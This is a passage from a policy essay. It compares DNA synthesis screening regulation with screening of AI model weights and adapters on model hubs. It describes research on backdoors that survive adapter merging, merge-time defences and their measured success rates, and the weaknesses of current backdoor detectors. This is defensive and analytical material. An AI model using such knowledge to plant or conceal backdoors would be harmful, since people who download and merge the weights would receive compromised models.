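The person merging the weights usually has a good reason to check the result, too. If they are combining adapters from strangers, they are more likely to be the victim than the attacker, and would want to know about a fault before releasing the model. By contrast, someone who splits a DNA order to get past screening knows what the pieces are for and will not submit the finished molecule for checking. DNA screening therefore has to catch the parts before they reach the customer, while the natural place to check for divided harm in weights is the finished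 model.

If a merged model fails a test, whoever merged it can leave out one part at a time and test again. Aharon and colleagues compared selections of adapters in this way to find which adapter had damaged their model's performance in mathematics. With five adapters, leaving out one at a time takes five more tests, whereas testing every combination of two or more would take 26.

Testing the whole merged model may still miss the harm. If the model has lost its safeguards, sending it harmful requests should reveal this. If it has a backdoor, whoever merges the weights has to search for an unknown trigger, like any other screener. A detector trained on single adapters may also need new training examples, because merging two adapters of rank 8 can produce an update of rank 16 with a different pattern of singular values.

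Many users combine adapters on their own computers and never publish the result. They hold all the parts, but few are likely to have the time or the tools to test the combination. A hub cannot test it for them because it doesn't know which adapters they combined.

### Defences applied during merging

Whoever merges the weights can also try to weaken any backdoor in the process, without first checking for one. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that researchers have developed only a few such defences.

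Merging sometimes reduces the harm, because each contributor's update makes up only a share of the total. Pawlak and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that merging several backdoored models could cancel out their backdoors. In Pawlak and colleagues' own experiments, however, some backdoors survived merging.

The defence that Pawlak and colleagues propose in *Backdoor Vectors* uses subtraction. The merger trains two models, one clean and one with a simple backdoor of the merger's own, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. The difference between their weights represents the known backdoor, and the merger subtracts some of it from the merged model:

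defended weights = merged weights − λ (weights with the known backdoor − clean weights)

λ sets how much to subtract. Subtraction can work against an unknown backdoor only if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, and the changes were somewhat similar. On a scale where 1 means two updates point in exactly the same direction, the changes made by one important type of backdoor scored between 0.60 and 0.72 against each other, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for complete updates for the same task.

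Pawlak and colleagues tested the defence on versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. In the main experiments, they merged ten models trained for the same classification task, one of which had a backdoor, and measured how often the trigger made the merged model choose the attacker's category. The defence reduced this rate from 27% to 11% on the CIFAR100 picture set and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet100, though the ImageNet100 results varied widely between runs. Accuracy on normal pictures dropped by about 0.7 percentage points in both cases.

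That reduction is useful and takes very little work, but a backdoor that still succeeds half the time is dangerous. The strongest attack in the study still succeeded more than 99% of the time on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues call their method a simple baseline rather than a final solution, and did not test it on language models.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, developed a more selective defence for diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They imagine an automated merging service that has all the contributed models, a trusted copy of the base and a few clean pictures. It does not know which contribution is compromised, if any, and may not reject one on suspicion alone. The defence works as follows:

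1. Divide each contributor's update into blocks that correspond to parts of the neural network.
2. Remove one block at a time and measure how the merged model's output changes, first on ordinary noisy pictures and then on pictures with added disturbances such as patches or textures.
3. Give a block a high risk score if its effect grows under disturbance and stays similar when the merging shares change. Lower the score if removing the block harms the model's normal work.
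4. Reduce the shares of the risky blocks, so that those parts of the model move back towards the base. Apply the strongest reduction that raises the error on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

This gives a merger an option that a hub doesn't have, which is to keep a suspect contribution but use less of it.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of two models, using four kinds of backdoor and two sets of pictures, one of small photographs of objects and animals and the other of celebrity portraits. Without the defence, ordinary merging made the backdoor ineffective in ten combinations. The backdoor worked between 48% and 100% of the time in three others, and 0.2% of the time in the last one. With the defence, the attacker's picture never appeared.

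The selective scoring may deserve less credit than this result suggests. In one combination that the researchers examined closely, reducing both entire updates by the same amount also stopped the backdoor and gave slightly better pictures. Choosing the blocks at random stopped it too, although picture quality varied. The defence was also sensitive to its settings, working with four or eight clean pictures but failing completely with sixteen.

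A defence that treats every merge as suspect can also damage harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues measured picture quality with a score that is lower for more realistic pictures. In one test on portraits, where ordinary merging had left no working backdoor, the defence worsened the score from 248 to 340. It did less damage when they merged two clean models trained on the small photographs, worsening the score from 50.4 to 51.2.

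Neither *Backdoor Vectors* nor *DiffSafeMerge* tested contributions that become harmful only in combination. Pawlak and colleagues assumed a single malicious contributor. Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of backdoored models, but each model already had a complete backdoor. Their defence scores contributors separately, so there is little reason to expect it to detect harm that depends on two contributors together.

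*From Parameters to Feature Space* describes a defence that trains a correction to counteract the backdoor in the merged model, then merges that correction into the model. The training is guided by the model's internal features instead of by direct edits to individual weights. Because the defence works on the finished model, whoever merges the contributions would not have to identify the responsible one. But this method, too, was designed for an attacker who supplies one compromised part.

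Zhang and colleagues list several methods that aim to preserve language models' safety training during merging. Some use artificial examples of safe answers, and others merge only selected layers. These methods could help people who merge models keep a model's refusals intact.

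## Voluntary and required screening

DNA providers screened orders for about twenty years though no law required it, while some competitors avoided the expense by not screening. The United States is now making parts of that practice mandatory. Screening is still voluntary for hubs that host contributed weights, and the AI laws passed so far mostly concern the companies that develop models.

### Voluntary screening of DNA, 2004 to 2023

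The main ideas in today's DNA synthesis rules go back at least to 2004. That year, as Epstein and colleagues recount, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that providers compare every order with the genomes of regulated pathogens. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines, and a clearing house that would investigate matches and look for related orders at other companies.

Congress passed a much narrower law that December. It made unauthorised synthesis of variola, the smallpox virus, a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and defined variola to include viruses with more than 85% of its gene sequence. DNA companies feared that this might cover vaccinia, the related virus used as smallpox vaccine, and that an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime. In 2006, after a *Guardian* reporter had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA without effective vetting,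 seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible rules before an accident or attack led to bad ones. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards that companies would have to follow, and proposed limiting federally funded researchers to suppliers that complied. Officials from several agencies met the following year to consider its report. They chose voluntary guidelines instead, because these could be updated easily as the science changed and the government would not have to set up a regulator. HHS published the guidelines in 2010.

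By then the industry had its present consortium, the IGSC. Its shared protocol was meant to stop buyers from going from company to company until they found one that did not screen. But joining the IGSC and following the HHS guidance were both optional, and HHS did not replace that guidance until October 2023.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. The 18 include strategies, letters from members of Congress and bills that never passed, so the increase mostly reflects growing interest in screening rather than new requirements.

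### The 2024 Framework and its interruption

In 2024 the government took up the advisory board's proposal to use research funding to promote screening. That April, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). OSTP's announcement described the Framework as encouraging providers to screen, but anyone who received federal life sciences funding would also have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the Framework.

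*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned start dates as 26 April 2025 for the first stage and 13 October 2026 for the second. The second stage, with the shorter minimum length, would also have required a way to detect when a customer could join several short sequences into a dangerous one.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the Framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he ordered OSTP to revise or replace the Framework within 90 days. He still supported screening, and asked for stronger enforcement and for ways to reach research without federal funding, an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States.

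The 90 days ended in early August 2025 with no replacement. ASPR, the HHS office in charge of the subject, said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the Framework and that an update would follow. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a new framework existed. Companies that prepared for the 2024 rules spent money without knowing whether their competitors would ever have to do the same.

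### The policy of 5 November 2026

The replacement finally came out 15 months late, as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Like the 2024 Framework, it works through buyers. It applies to organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. The main change is that a supplier's own declaration is no longer enough. According to CITI Program and NTI, the system will work like this:

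1. NIST writes the standards for screening and verifies the organisations that do it, which the policy calls Screeners.
2. A supplier sends each order of 50 bases or more to a verified Screener. It also checks its customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records.
3. HHS, together with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of the suppliers that meet these conditions, called Adherent Suppliers.
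4. Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers on the list.

The same system applies to benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 Framework covered their sale. Under the new policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified Screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, so a false assurance could lead to a fraud case. These penalties now give universities a strong reason to control purchases that individual laboratories used to make on their own.

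The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, so the last of them should apply from about 11 October 2027. NIST has a great deal to do before then, and its duties under the policy are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted in the news report by 王, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, expects institutions' biosafety officers to have much more work.

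The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no means of enforcing this. A supplier with some customers covered by the policy and some who are not may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also objects that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, for which it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. She supports screening as one of several measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, also place DNA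 screening within a wider programme that includes detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and preparing a response.

### The bill to cover every provider

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would extend screening to the private customers that the policy leaves out by placing the duty on sellers, regardless of who funds their customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026.

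| | National Policy of November 2026 | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers that want their business | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Who writes the rules | NIST, for screening standards | The Department of Commerce, with NIST's support |
| How officials check | NIST verifies Screeners and tests them and suppliers | Audits, with adversarial tests at random intervals |
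| Penalty | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| How it could end | A new administration can change it | Congress would have to repeal it |

The sums in the bill are statutory damages, though people often call them fines. A court could award them after the Attorney General brought a civil case. A company that failed an audit would first get a grace period to correct the problem.

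The bill also tries to limit the burden on honest customers and small companies. Providers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. A company could ask the government for help with an ambiguous result. Officials could provisionally add a newly discovered danger to the list of sequences without waiting for the full procedure.

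The definition covers sales to people in the United States, so an American company that sold only to customers abroad would apparently fall outside it. NTI wants the final law to cover foreign customers too.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a science policy tracker, lists no later action. On 12 November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills left over from this Congress will lapse before the next one starts in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce a new version. States could act sooner. Legislators in New York and California have introduced screening bills, and California has had a law on DNA purchases by its public universities since 2022.

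Support for a federal law is unusually broad. GEN published the open letter of 3 June 2026, whose signatories include life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers, also lists as signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and the leaders of American DNA companies.

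The DNA companies' support makes commercial sense. If a sequence check costs £0.53, a customer check costs £73, and 5% of orders are flagged for a customer check, screening adds about £4.20 to the average order. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less or keep the difference. The preamble of the November policy acknowledges this problem, and a law that applies to every company would remove it.

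### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

The UK published voluntary screening guidance for providers and users in October 2024. It resembles the HHS guidance of 2023. Mehta and Hopkins note that the UK guidance has no enforcement comparable to the American funding condition.

The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further than any rule now in force in the United States. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. That maximum is higher than the $750,000 in the Senate bill for any company with revenue above about $15 million. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

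New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory and leave the details to a regulator. The bill has stalled because the coalition parties disagree about the parts on genetically modified organisms.

China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese providers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could influence such countries through trade. US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business would have to meet US conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. That figure is plausible only if foreign companies then screen all their customers, not just the American ones.

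### How many DNA companies screen voluntarily

After two decades, voluntary screening covers most large DNA providers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, looked at a worldwide map of more than 700 providers and found that only a small fraction had screening that an outsider could identify.

The rest may screen without advertising it. The map also counts companies rather than orders, so a workshop with ten customers counts as much as a multinational. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Still, a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one company that doesn't do it. Zakaria and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to governments that have not yet considered the subject, rather than to opposition from the companies. If that is right,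 a requirement might meet little resistance in those countries, but companies there would also need affordable tools.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- Someone with bad intentions cannot easily find out which companies might let an order through.
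- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
- In realistic tests, 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern.

If the last target refers to the companies that screen, meeting the first and last targets exactly would leave 28% of all companies without effective screening (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The second target matters because of that 28%. It also conflicts somewhat with the November policy, because HHS's public list of approved suppliers will show which companies are not on it. Some companies may be missing only because they have no federally funded customers.

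### What model hubs promise

Model hubs do not yet have even a voluntary common screening standard like the one DNA companies had in 2009. Groups such as OpenSSF have agreed on how to sign a model, but a signing standard does not cover which uploads to refuse, and each hub decides that for itself.

Hugging Face has the best documented rules. Its content policy bans models designed for attacks, but not all models that never refuse requests. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models without safeguards, which did not clearly break this policy. The site removes confirmed malware, often within a day or two. But the company has promised users less than a DNA provider promises under the IGSC protocol, because it lets users download files while it scans them and does not promise to look for backdoors.

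A company can change such rules whenever it likes. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, and as the site's owner it will be able to make screening stricter or looser. It has the money to do more, and it already signs its own models. It also sells the chips that people use to run models, so it has a commercial interest in making as many models available as possible. It is unclear from this what Nvidia will do, and no contract or law lets users hold it to the present standard.

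### Legal duties on developers

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on providers, the people or companies that develop a model and release it under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, including by simulating attacks, and report serious incidents. Developers who release their weights openly are exempt from some of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

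These duties rarely apply to people who contribute adapters. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A volunteer who trains a LoRA at home uses a tiny fraction of that. When a developer uploads a model to a repository, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider, not the company that runs the repository.

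California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover even fewer companies. Both apply to developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a hub to check what its users upload.

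### Legal duties on hosts and distributors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, most of which apply from December 2027. Under its preamble, hosting a product on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, so a hub does not take on a manufacturer's duties by storing a file. A manufacturer must take care that the outside components it builds into a product, including open-source ones, do not make the product insecure. A company that sold an application containing a stranger's adapter might therefore have to check the adapter. It is less certain how the Act applies to weights on their own, because it defines software as computer code.

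Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires a hosting service to let people report illegal content, deal with their reports, and give uploaders reasons when it removes their material. But the Act rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store. European legislators who wanted to require hubs to screen weights would have to define a specific duty compatible with that rule or change the law.

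British law on child-abuse imagery can hinder testing. Producing such images is a crime, so a tester who checked whether a model could make them risked committing one. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. The amendment does not require hubs to have every image model tested. The same bill makes it an offence for anyone to possess or distribute a model made for producing such images.

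China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. These companies must use base models from lawful sources, which gives them some responsibility for weights made by others. A separate rule on labelling AI-generated content, in effect since September 2025, requires app stores to ask whether an app generates such content and to verify its labelling arrangements before listing it. Of these laws, this rule comes closest to requiring distributors to screen what they host, but it covers apps and their labels rather than model weights.

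None of these laws requires a hub to examine weights for backdoors or missing safeguards before it publishes them. The duties fall mainly on developers of large models, companies that offer products or services, and hosts that already know about something illegal.

### Arguments for making hubs screen

The case for a law on screening DNA orders applies partly to model weights. A hub that screens carefully pays for computing and reviewers, delays its contributors and annoys some of them with false alarms, while a hub that accepts everything grows faster. If every hub had to meet the same standard, careful hubs would not lose contributors by screening. NTI and the DNA companies make the same argument about synthesis. The four AI executives who signed the June letter asked Congress for a law on DNA orders, not model hubs.

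Requiring screening could also correct a mismatch in incentives. The hub chooses how much to spend on screening, but the people who download a malicious file bear most of the harm. A company that merges adapters passes any problem on to its own customers.

A screening requirement would be easier to apply broadly to model weights than to DNA, at least at first. There are more than 700 DNA companies, while a rule covering Hugging Face and a few other hubs would apply to a large share of public model downloads. Legislators could also limit the rule to the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads.

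People disagree more about models that openly lack safeguards. Alan Woodward's concern about mass distribution supports a rule against hosting them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann would presumably see that rule as censorship of a general tool. More accurate tests would not settle the disagreement, because neither disputes what the models do.

### Arguments against

Mehta and Hopkins support compulsory DNA screening, but they warn that a mandate can become a compliance exercise with little security value if there are no validated ways to measure whether screening works. This objection is serious for weights, because a hub could run a backdoor scanner on every upload, keep perfect records and still miss most of the backdoors, while its compliance certificate would make users less careful.

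Cost is a weaker objection for a large hub than for a small one. Tanveer's scanner took 7 to 146 seconds per model. If that range held for all uploads, scanning Hugging Face's 2,500 new repositories a day would take about 5 to 101 hours of machine time, which five machines could manage. Reviewing the flags would be more expensive. A small host would have fewer uploads, but it would still need detectors for each base model and someone to interpret the results. Mehta and Hopkins see the same danger in DNA rules, where large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and may end up with less competition. They suggest outside screening services and public standards. A volunteer project could use such services too, if they existed for weights at an affordable price.

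Open-source organisations have opposed rules that would make sharing model components risky. During the negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profit groups asked legislators to clarify that developing open-source components together and placing them in public repositories would not subject developers to the Act's requirements. They were concerned about volunteers who could not afford a compliance department. That concern applies more strongly to a rule that would require uploaders to prove their identity or supply their training data.

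Rejected contributors may also move their uploads to a hub in another country or a file-sharing service, where the files work just as well. DNA, by contrast, is a physical product that someone has to make and ship, so a government can ask where a laboratory bought it. The American trade argument is therefore weak for weights. A foreign DNA company loses sales if it ignores US conditions, but a foreign hub that offers free downloads has no sales to lose.

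The November policy regulates the buyer, which suggests a partial answer. A government could similarly require its agencies and contractors to use only weights that had passed certain checks, wherever the files came from. The Cyber Resilience Act already places a somewhat similar duty on manufacturers. A rule for agencies and contractors would not protect hobbyists, and inspectors would find a copied file harder to trace than a DNA invoice. But it would give careful hubs a commercial advantage, and uploaders could not avoid it by posting the weights elsewhere.

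### Whether weight tests are ready for a rule

DNA matching became a requirement only after companies had used it for more than twenty years, HHS had published a definition of a sequence of concern, and NIST had tested six tools on the same fragments. NIST still has to write the standards that the November policy depends on.

For malicious code, hubs are close to that point. A rule could require a hub to hold each new file until its scans have finished, which would have helped with the fake Qwen2 model that people downloaded while it was still queued for some scanners. It could also require hubs to block confirmed malware instead of only labelling it, and to accept new weights only in formats that cannot run code. None of these measures depends on detecting backdoors. The rule should not make hubs block everything a scanner flags, because PickleScan flagged a quarter of the harmless files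 in one comparison.

Tests for backdoors are much further from ready, though their published scores can suggest otherwise. The February 2026 detector for adapters made no errors in its test, so it would easily meet the pass marks that NIST and the tool developers proposed for DNA screening. Microsoft's scanner would fail, because its hit rate was 88% and the proposed minimum is 95%. But Microsoft's scanner doesn't need examples of a trigger to search for it, while the February detector was tested only on triggers used in its calibration. A regulator who copied the DNA pass marks could approve the tool that is less useful against an unfamiliar backdoor.

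Test scores are more informative for DNA screening than for backdoor detection because NIST's fragments came from real regulated organisms, the same ones that providers look for in orders, while backdoor detectors are tested on backdoors that researchers planted. The US programme TrojAI came closest to NIST's test by giving different teams the same hidden models to classify.

Regulators could pay for a similar shared test on current language models and adapters, with new triggers in each round and enough clean models to measure false alarms. Hubs could take part voluntarily, as the DNA tool developers did with NIST. Regulators could wait to require a passing result until detectors do well on triggers and base models their developers have not seen.
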